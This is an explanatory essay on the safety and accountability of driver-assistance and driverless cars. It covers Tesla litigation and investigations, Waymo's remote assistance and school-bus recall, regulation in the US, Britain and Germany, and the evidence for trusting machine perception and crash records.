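The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the total to about $172 million (43 + 3 × 43). A manufacturers' association argues that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). Benavides's estate and Angulo reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective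 and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, with the appeal still pending, Tesla again asked the court to vacate the verdict and blamed McGee's recklessness (Curley 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

Both sides can be right about McGee. He was reckless to take his eyes off the road at that speed, and he may also have been more willing to do so because he thought the car would stop.

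### Investigations of Tesla's supervised software

Tesla now sells a more capable system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Despite the name, it is a driver-assistance system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has opened several investigations into the two systems.

| Opened | What NHTSA is examining | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Whether a 2023 recall fixed Autopilot's weak controls against misuse | 2.03 million in the recall |
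| October 2024, upgraded March 2026 | Whether Full Self-Driving detects poor visibility and warns the driver | About 3.2 million |
| October 2025 | Traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving | 2.88 million |

The recall made Autopilot's alerts more prominent and let Tesla suspend the steering function for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall. Digital Trends reports that NHTSA then found crashes in cars that had received the fix.

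NHTSA expanded the visibility investigation after nine crashes, one of them fatal. It is concerned that the system may not recognise glare or dust, or may not warn the driver adequately. The driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to watch the road whether or not a warning sounds, but someone who relies on warnings may take silence to mean the road is clear.

When NHTSA opened the traffic-violation investigation, it was reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Chinese repost of a news agency report. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. The investigation covers every car with the software, so its size doesn't show how dangerous the software is. Assessing the danger would also require knowing how far those cars drove with the software on and how often human drivers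 crash on similar roads.

Investigators can also struggle to establish who was controlling a car. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he was using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that NTSB investigators later found he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the system. NHTSA is also investigating the crash, according to Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). The driver's account and the NTSB's finding can both be true, because a driver can switch a system on and then override it, perhaps by pressing the wrong pedal.

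That calls for caution about a crash in Fairfield, California, in October 2026. A Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. If he was right, the car failed to stop for flares and emergency lights, and its monitoring failed to get him to take over.

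Tesla's own messaging may make drivers less attentive. When asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using the system, Elon Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state. Germany's transport ministry has called the name Full Self-Driving misleading, and Tesla has offered to sell the system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving.

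### Who controls the car, and who must answer for it

A supervising driver has full formal authority, since she can brake or steer at any time, and the law expects her to do so when necessary. After the Fairfield crash, California's highway police repeated that driver assistance does not relieve drivers of responsibility. Prosecutors have charged ordinary drivers as well as test operators. In 2022 they charged a Tesla driver with manslaughter after his car, on Autopilot, ran a red light and killed two people. NHPR describes it as probably the first felony case against someone using a partially automated system.

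Effective authority lies mostly with the system, because the software steers the car until somebody intervenes. Vasquez was steering for only 0.02 of the 5.6 seconds between the detection of Herzberg and the impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to act. But her power to intervene depended on continuous attention, and people are bad at continuously watching a machine that rarely needs their help.

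In Athey and colleagues' model, having the final say motivates the worker. Vasquez had the final say, a rule against phones and a job that depended on following that rule, but she still looked away from the road for a third of the drive. An operator may go hundreds of trips without needing to use her authority.

Much of the outcome depended on decisions that other people made before the driver got into the car. Uber's engineers chose the one-second pause, and its managers decided that one employee was enough. None of them had a legal duty to watch that street. If the driver alone is held responsible for a crash that such choices made more likely, she becomes what some scholars call a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system she only partly controls.

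There is still a good case for keeping some of the duty on the driver. Only she can see the road ahead, and at Level 2 nobody else can be relied on to notice the system's mistakes. If she bore no responsibility, she would have even less reason to watch the road. But a carmaker can change the monitoring or the braking in millions of cars with one software update. Dividing the fault, as the Florida jury did, gives both a reason to prevent crashes.

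Level 3 would ease the mismatch for most of a journey, because a driver could read a message without neglecting her duty. The mismatch would return with each request to take over, when she would become responsible for a car already travelling at 110 km/h on a road she had not been watching.

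## Driverless cars and the people who assist them remotely

A robotaxi drives itself at Level 4, so nobody on board has a duty to watch the road. When the car requests help, it comes from a worker who may be on another continent. Companies call this remote assistance, and most insist that the worker only advises.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote assistance workers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, compared the job to that of a dispatcher who gives information to a human driver (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, objected to Markey's comparison with aircraft dispatchers because its workers answer one request, usually within seconds, and move on to another car rather than following one car through its journey.

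### One request, step by step

Suppose a delivery van is blocking a Waymo car's lane, and the car can't tell whether the van is about to leave. According to Waymo's letter, the car may send a request for help even if it could proceed confidently by itself. The company's system passes the request to an available worker certified for that kind of task. The simplest tasks are checking whether a car is empty or clean, and harder ones include drawing a path around an obstacle.

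The car keeps driving or waiting while the worker reviews the situation. Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the software resolves the question before the worker answers. If the worker answers first, the software checks the answer against current sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, the worker proposed that it merge again, and it did.

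About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. They work from four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and roughly half are in the United States. Only an American team handles collisions, contact with the police and towing.

Waymo calls the onboard system the "primary, real-time authority" for safe operation. This is right for emergencies, because only the software can brake in time. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and about 250 milliseconds for one in the Philippines. If a worker in the Philippines needed two seconds to react to a child running into the road, a car at 35 mph would travel about 39 metres before her command reached it.

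Other companies divide the work differently.

| Company | What remote workers normally do | Whether they can drive the car |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths on request | No, but a US team can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet, and suggest paths on request | No |
| Tesla | Advise the car, change its path, or nudge it forwards or backwards | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

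Waymo says it has never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla's workers sometimes do more than advise. They can take direct control of a car, but only when it is stopped or nearly stopped and other measures have failed. The company says this avoids waiting for someone to come and move a stranded car.

### What the companies would not tell Markey

The main complaint in Senator Edward J. Markey's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, was that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their workers intervene. Waymo argued that the number of requests is not very informative, because the software resolves most of them alone. That is a fair point, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan, which would come close to measuring the workers' influence. Waymo withheld that figure as a trade secret.

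Senator Markey also objected that Waymo alone uses overseas workers, who need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) quotes his original letter, in which he warned that hostile actors might seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. Representative Buddy Carter separately asked the Transportation Department to investigate the Philippine centres, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Waymo replies that it trains these workers on local road rules and that its cars can reject unsafe guidance, whoever sends it.

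Markey's concern about signal delay applies less to remote advice than to remote driving. He cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Another tenth of a second matters little when a car is stationary. The concern applies more to Tesla, whose car would move about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds at its top speed under remote control. Tesla did not disclose its delays.

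### A wrong answer in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its red lights, even if they are coming the other way. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for one. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and the assistant answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out and children were boarding, but it hit nobody.

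The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the car was stationary before the assistant's answer and moved after it, which strongly suggests that the answer contributed. The earlier test of influence asks whether the car's movement would have changed if the advice had changed. By that test, the assistant probably decided whether the car broke the law.

Markey argued that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. Waymo made the narrower claim that its cars are designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions. A car can check whether a cyclist is in a suggested path, but if it requested help because it could not interpret the scene, it has much less information with which to check the answer. The software was like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, and the person it consulted had effective authority.

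The assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so neither the distance to the Philippines nor a foreign licence explains the mistake. Stricter hiring rules might not have prevented it. Waymo could require two assistants to agree before a car passes a stopped school bus, but both would see the same pictures and could make the same mistake. It could also keep the car stopped whenever the car's estimate conflicts with the assistant's answer.

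Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, so human drivers did no better. Their lapses don't excuse the assistant's, but they show that the right comparison is with how people actually drive, not with perfect driving.

Markey had also asked about every crash or near miss to which remote assistance contributed. On 17 February, five weeks after the Austin incident, Waymo declined to answer, citing confidentiality. The NTSB made the assistant's answer public on 3 March.

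### The recall and the second investigation

Most of the early school-bus violations had a different cause. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As the company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped for a school bus could now classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

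Waymo traced the fault in October and sent a fix to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall, which required no visit to a garage because the cars already had the new software. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, one of them just after a student crossed in front of the car. It asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when children travel to and from school, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed its software fix was enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

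The January incident came after that fix, as did another in Austin on 25 March, which the NTSB is also investigating, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the company gave no count of uncited violations, and schools were closed for part of that time.

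The query matters for remote assistance because fixing the "priority vehicle" fault in software would not stop a remote worker from misreading a bus. NHTSA has not yet determined how many of the later violations involved that kind of mistake.

### When many cars ask at once

Seventy people can assist 3,000 cars only if the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. KALW's *New federal bill would create safety regulations for driverless cars* (2026) reports that the outage stalled Waymos across the city.

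Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars also sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the workers fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

In an invented example, 70 remote workers assist 3,000 cars, and each request takes half a minute. The workers can answer 140 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once an hour, so only 50 requests arrive each minute. But if 1,000 cars reach junctions where the traffic lights are out at the same time, the last car waits about seven minutes for an answer, and the lights may be out at the next junction too.

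Several of the companies told Markey that their cars are designed to find a safe place to stop if they cannot reach a remote worker in time. That is a good rule for one car with a bad connection, but hundreds of cars following it in the same streets can block a fire engine, and a car stuck in the middle of a junction is not in a safe place.

Waymo responded by updating its fleet so that cars receive information about a power cut and cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the queue by taking decisions away from the remote workers. It is probably the right choice for dark traffic lights, but it also removes the human check that the company had considered worthwhile.

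### What the developer settles in advance

No remote worker is involved for nearly all of a trip. Engineers decided months earlier how fast the car drives, how closely it follows other vehicles, when it yields and what makes it stop. Waymo says its cars keep strictly to posted speed limits, which many human drivers exceed.

A single number can matter a great deal. Suppose a car wants to turn across a stream of traffic in which a vehicle passes every five seconds on average, at random intervals. If λ is the number of vehicles per second and T the shortest gap in seconds that the software will accept, the average wait is

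(e^(λT) − 1 − λT)/λ.

Here λ is 0.2. If the developer sets T at four seconds, the car waits about two seconds on average. The average wait rises to nearly six seconds when T is six, and to almost 12 when T is eight. A larger gap protects people in the oncoming cars but delays the people waiting behind the driverless car. The developer makes this trade-off for the whole fleet, rather than for a single car as a human driver does.

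Waymo's recalls show what happens when such priorities conflict. The school-bus fault came from ranking "do not obstruct a bus" above "do not pass a stopped one". On faster roads, cars could slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo also recalled 3,871 cars after cars drove into motorway construction zones. In a filing quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the company blamed software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", a failure to recognise the zones, or both.

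Software updates can correct these choices quickly. Waymo changed the behaviour of its whole fleet in under two weeks, and nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers that fast. But an update had also introduced the school-bus fault. A passenger who rode safely in August could not have known in September that the same car would now treat a school bus differently.

Philosophers have paid more attention to a rarer choice, where every available path hits somebody. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that people approve of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but would rather ride in one that protects them. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed letting passengers choose their car's setting, on a scale from altruistic to selfish. Gogoll and Müller argue for a mandatory setting in *Autonomous Cars*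 (2017). They object that people given the choice would mostly protect themselves, which could leave everyone less safe than under a common rule. Letting passengers choose would also give pedestrians no say in the setting of a car that hits them.

A setting like this works only if the car can identify the people it is about to hit. Uber's test car in Tempe never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Ordinary settings, such as the car's speed near a school, probably save more lives, and they don't require anyone to rank the people in front of the car. A car that approaches a school at 25 mph instead of 35 needs only about half the braking distance.

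### What passengers, police and cities can command

A Waymo passenger can choose or change the destination and ask the car to pull over, but the software decides where and when it is safe to stop. In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée had no driver to appeal to when the Waymo they were riding in drove into a motorway construction zone with police in pursuit. Slade told CBS News that the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). It eventually left the motorway and stopped in a residential area.

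Police officers have the legal right to direct traffic, but they can direct a driverless car only if its software recognises what they are doing. On 6 November 2026 a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Officers had to block it with their vehicles, and the patrol told reporters it had no communication with the company about the incident, according to Freedom Bunker.

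California had required such communication since July. GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) describes state rules that require companies to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds, install a two-way voice link in each car and keep cars out of areas that officials close in an emergency. These measures can clear a stalled car from a fire scene. They are too slow for a moving car, which travels more than 800 metres in 30 seconds at 65 mph, so an officer on the road needs the car to obey her signals directly.

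A driverless car can crash even when it follows an officer's directions. In November 2026 Waymo filed a recall after one of its cars did so, lost sight of the officer behind an obstruction and had a collision. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company had finished updating the fleet on 6 November, the day of the Interstate 280 incident.

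California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted further rules in April 2026. They let police cite the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, since there is no driver to ticket. They also let the department restrict part of a company's service without shutting it all down. On 11 November the department used this power to bar driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state until the company shows that it has fixed the problem that led to the ban. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

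In California, the state has the power to restrict driverless cars, while cities mostly have to make requests. A restriction changes what hundreds of cars do the next day, which comes much closer to controlling the fleet than a citation for one manoeuvre. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from children, without success. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state's transportation secretary to ask for new standards after several serious traffic disruptions, according to KQED.

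A California bill, SB 1246, would give local emergency crews more power. As Cal Cities' *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* described it in August 2026, the bill would require companies to send someone to the scene of an accident or obstruction and to disable a car when first responders request it. A company would face penalties if its car blocked first responders for more than 30 minutes.

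Federal regulators have so far relied on pressure. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, including by driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. The letter set no performance standard. A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would turn its demands into law. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), the bill would

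- require a hotline at all hours, with answers within 30 seconds;
- let officials close an area to driverless cars for up to 72 hours, with two minutes to comply;
- give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how the cars behave around emergency crews;
- impose civil penalties on companies that fail to comply.

The closure power would let local officials order closures that they can now only request. The behaviour standards address what went wrong on Interstate 280, but they would take the longest to introduce.

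### A company or a named supervisor

Britain and Germany have each written a law for cars without drivers, but the two laws take different approaches. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can legally drive itself only if an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, takes responsibility for how it drives. The car must drive at least as well as a careful and competent human driver. If the car runs a red light, the regulator pursues the company, which can face fines, orders to change the software or the loss of its authorisation. Managers who hide safety information can face criminal charges.

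If nobody in the car can take over the driving, the Act also requires a licensed operator to oversee the journey and deal with breakdowns. The operator and the authorised company may be the same firm. If they are separate firms, a wrong answer from a remote worker could lead to a dispute between them.

Much of the British scheme still depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government promised small passenger pilots from spring 2026 and full implementation of the authorisation system in the second half of 2027.

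Germany's law on driverless cars has been in force since July 2021, and a 2022 ordinance supplies the technical details. The law requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres remotely but does not have to watch it continuously. When the car cannot proceed within its rules, it proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the information needed to judge it. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must not carry it out and must bring itself to a safe stop. Before the first trip, authorities must also approve the area where the car will operate.

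The law also requires a car to put human life above property when it can't protect both in a crash. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not choose between them by personal characteristics such as age or sex, so a passenger could not lawfully set it to favour the young.

The two designs would treat the Austin incident differently. Under the British Act, the regulator could hold the authorised company to account for passing the bus without first deciding whether the software or the assistant was at fault. This would give the company a strong reason to ask its workers better questions. Under the German law, a qualified person would have a legal duty to assess the manoeuvre before approving it, a more demanding task than answering "No" to a prompt.

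But a named supervisor can also become a convenient person to blame. She may have to decide within seconds from a camera image while other cars wait for her help, and the manufacturer determines what she sees and what the car proposes. German law gives her some protection by requiring the vehicle's keeper to insure her against liability and by giving the manufacturer and the keeper duties of their own. An investigation may still go no further than the supervisor, as the criminal case in Tempe went no further than Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat.

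## Grounds for trusting a machine that perceives differently

A remote worker who helps a driverless car usually judges from camera images, while the car may also have measurements that no eye can make. A lidar sensor sends out pulses of laser light and times their return, which works equally well in the dark. A pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has travelled about 60 metres, so the object is about 30 metres away. Radar can also measure how fast an object is approaching. Neither measurement identifies the object. Uber's test car in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg but never classified her as a pedestrian.

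A detective comparing two photographs of faces looks at features such as noses and hairlines. Given the same photographs, a face recognition program turns each into a list of numbers and measures the distance between the lists. Suppose each list had only three numbers, and the suspect's were (0.2, 0.9, 0.4). A candidate with (0.3, 0.8, 0.5) is at a distance of √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.17. Another, with (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), is at about 0.99, so the program ranks him lower. Real lists are much longer, and no engineer decided what each number should stand for.

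### Do people and machines make the same mistakes?

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different images. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed a measure called error consistency, which shows whether two observers fail on the same images more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

Suppose a person and a program each identify 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on about 64 pictures (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on about 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so their results would agree on 68. Error consistency, written κ, is

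κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

| Pictures both get wrong | Pictures on which their results agree | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68 | 0 |
| 12 | 84 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 |

According to Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, two equally accurate observers would have a κ of 0.5 if one copied the other's results on half of the pictures and answered independently on the rest.

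Early findings suggested that convolutional networks, the type used in face recognition, perceive images very differently from people. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed a standard network a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. The network's top answer was "Indian elephant", whereas people mostly go by shape. Two years later, Geirhos and colleagues tested networks and people on pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, using κ to measure how much their errors overlapped beyond chance. It was only 0.068 between one widely used network and people, compared with 0.331 between one person and another. The networks mostly failed on the same pictures as each other.

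Later research has weakened parts of this account. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object that the conflicting pictures spread the misleading texture across the background as well as the object, which made it hard for a network to ignore. People in the original test also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. The standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they suppressed texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. On the shuffled pictures, people kept 76% of their accuracy and a newer version of the same network kept 62%, so the way engineers had trained the standard network caused much of its weakness.

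Unequal accuracy can also make κ misleadingly low. Suppose a person gets 95 of 100 pictures right and a program gets 60. Even if the program fails on all five pictures the person gets wrong, κ is only about 0.15. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that differences in accuracy explain at least part of the low consistency Geirhos and colleagues reported.

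When Klein and colleagues added margins of error to results for 52 networks, people still agreed with one another more than with the networks, though many of the differences between networks could have been due to chance. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared people and networks on distorted pictures, grouped by how hard people found them. Models trained on both images and text made the most human-like mistakes, but none came close to the consistency between two people. Older convolutional networks resembled people fairly well on mildly distorted pictures and hardly at all on some badly blurred or noisy ones. A program that fails like a person on good photographs may therefore fail quite differently on a still from a security camera.

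These experiments used everyday objects, such as cats and chairs, and none tested a police face search or a robotaxi. They make it likely that such systems have unfamiliar weaknesses, but they can't show what those weaknesses are.

Changes that people cannot see can fool image-recognition networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to people, but a network that had labelled it correctly became 99.3% confident that it showed a gibbon. Many tiny changes can add up. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If a slight change to each one moves the network's score by 0.0001, and someone chooses all the changes to push the score in the same direction, the total shift is about 15. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical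 shift of about 0.04. Such failures are therefore unlikely to happen by accident, but a person checking the picture by eye would not notice a deliberate one.

### Guessing where the machine will fail

People often judge a machine by what they themselves find difficult. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a system was less accurate if it had failed on an easy task than if it had failed on a hard one. This is a sensible way to judge a human colleague, because someone who can't recognise a face in a sharp photograph will probably do worse with a blurred one. But a machine that fails on one sharp photograph may still be excellent with most blurred ones, and success with a blurred photograph doesn't guarantee success with a sharp one.

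The mistake matters most when a reviewer has to choose what to check. Suppose a program gets 10 of 100 pictures wrong, and she has time to check the 20 that look hardest to her. If the program tends to fail on the pictures she finds hard, perhaps eight of its mistakes will be among them. She can expect to find only two if its mistakes are unrelated to what she finds hard. A related problem affected the volunteers who accepted a face recognition system's errors on pairs of faces that people usually judge correctly, because those pairs gave them little reason to expect a mistake.

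People only partly excuse an AI's mistakes when the task is difficult. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) asked people to rate an AI that looked for people on railway tracks. They gave it about 95 out of 100 when it found everybody, but only about 70 when it missed people who were barely visible.

Experience doesn't reliably correct these expectations. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people did not learn over several trials to predict an image classifier's performance. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against it. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), people predicted whether a program, now very old, would answer questions about pictures correctly. They were right 54% of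 the time, while always predicting success would have scored 50%. Specialists may do better. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018) mentions a shorter version of the task in which a researcher who worked on such programs scored 80% and one from another area of computer vision scored 60%, but this is anecdotal evidence from only two people.

A reviewer should therefore decide what to check from records of where the system has failed, and use her own sense of which cases are hard only as a supplement.

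### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Trusting someone, in her account, means relying on that person's goodwill. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk, but he would not have betrayed them by sleeping in, because he did not walk for their benefit. A driverless car has no goodwill, so a passenger can rely on it but cannot trust it in this sense, though the people who built and tested it can betray her trust.

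Researchers who study automation often use "trust" more loosely. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, cites a definition that amounts to being willing to accept AI and believe its suggestions. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023), however, quotes one much closer to Baier's, in which people make themselves vulnerable because they judge that another's intentions or values resemble their own.

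People's willingness to accept a machine is poor evidence that they should. Horowitz and colleagues found that Americans who had used ride-hailing apps were more favourable to autonomous vehicles, although nobody learns how well software drives by riding with a human driver. Users need calibrated trust, which means relying on a system only as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants.

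*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) summarises three bases for trust in automation identified by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See. *Performance* is how reliably the system achieves the user's goals, *process* is how it works inside, and *purpose* is what its designers meant it to do and whether that suits the user. A track record is evidence of performance, while technical understanding and explanations help people assess process. Accountable institutions mainly support trust in purpose, because they can make a developer answer for what it built.

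### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

A track record is the most direct of these grounds, because people can count a car's crashes without knowing how it perceives the road. But a track record for rare events takes a very long time to build. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers, who at the time caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States.

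Let F be the human death rate per mile. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a chance of about e^(−Fn) of driving n miles without a death. For 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse, that chance must fall to 5%, so

n = ln(20) / F = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same method, one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 578 million.

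Less serious crashes provide evidence much sooner. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, fewer than four million miles without an injury would be enough. But a car could cause fewer injuries overall and still be more likely to kill, for example if it avoided minor collisions in traffic but failed to recognise a lorry stopped on a motorway.

The calculation also assumes that the fleet stays the same. A software update changes the driver slightly, so the miles driven before it are good evidence about the updated driver only if the update changed nothing important. Waymo's school-bus fault, which came with an update, shows how hard that is to know in advance.

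### Waymo's crash record

By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company reported roughly 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Earlier that year, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano published a peer-reviewed analysis of the first 56.7 million miles, which found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

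Insurance claims also suggest that Waymo's driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers, and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Swiss Re has its own expertise in risk, but the study was not fully independent because Waymo staff took part. Outsiders can check much of the crash count because companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but the mileage figures come from Waymo.

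These reductions are too large to be luck and are strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people on the streets where Waymo collected the data. The evidence on deaths is far weaker. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one in four chance of driving that far without a death. Some deaths are also weak evidence about the software. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car.

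Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that driverless fleets have not travelled far enough to show whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do. He also objects to judging safety only by an average, because a car could save lives overall while moving risk onto particular people, such as pedestrians.

Safety comparisons also depend on which human drivers are the benchmark. The average for human drivers includes drunk people and people in old cars with bad brakes. Beating that average benefits a city if driverless cars replace such drivers. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver in a new car needs to know how the robotaxi compares with sober drivers in new cars.

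### What an average leaves out

A good average can hide a serious fault. Suppose a self-driving fleet drives 99 million miles on ordinary streets and one million through construction zones.

| | Human crashes per million miles | Fleet crashes per million miles | Expected human crashes | Fleet crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary streets | 4 | 0.8 | 396 | 79 |
| Construction zones | 8 | 40 | 8 | 40 |
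| Total | | | 404 | 119 |

The fleet has about 70% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, even though it is five times as dangerous as they are in construction zones. If the company expands onto roads with many such zones, its past average will overstate its safety there. Waymo's published comparisons covered mainly city streets, so they could not have shown whether its cars were ready for freeway construction zones, which later led California to ban the cars from freeways.

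The accuracy of face recognition also varies with the photograph and the person in it. A program that is excellent with sharp pictures may do badly with dark ones, and the one behind Britain's national police database can make false matches far more often for Black women than for White women. A detective with a blurred picture of a Black woman should therefore not rely much on the program's overall accuracy.

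Users can ask for results from cases like their own, but the more similar the cases must be, the fewer there are. A fleet might need years to collect enough miles in snow, and a police force may never have enough searches for older Black women to estimate the error rate well. When there are too few similar cases, users have to assume that the machine will work much as it did in other cases, and they need some other reason to believe that.

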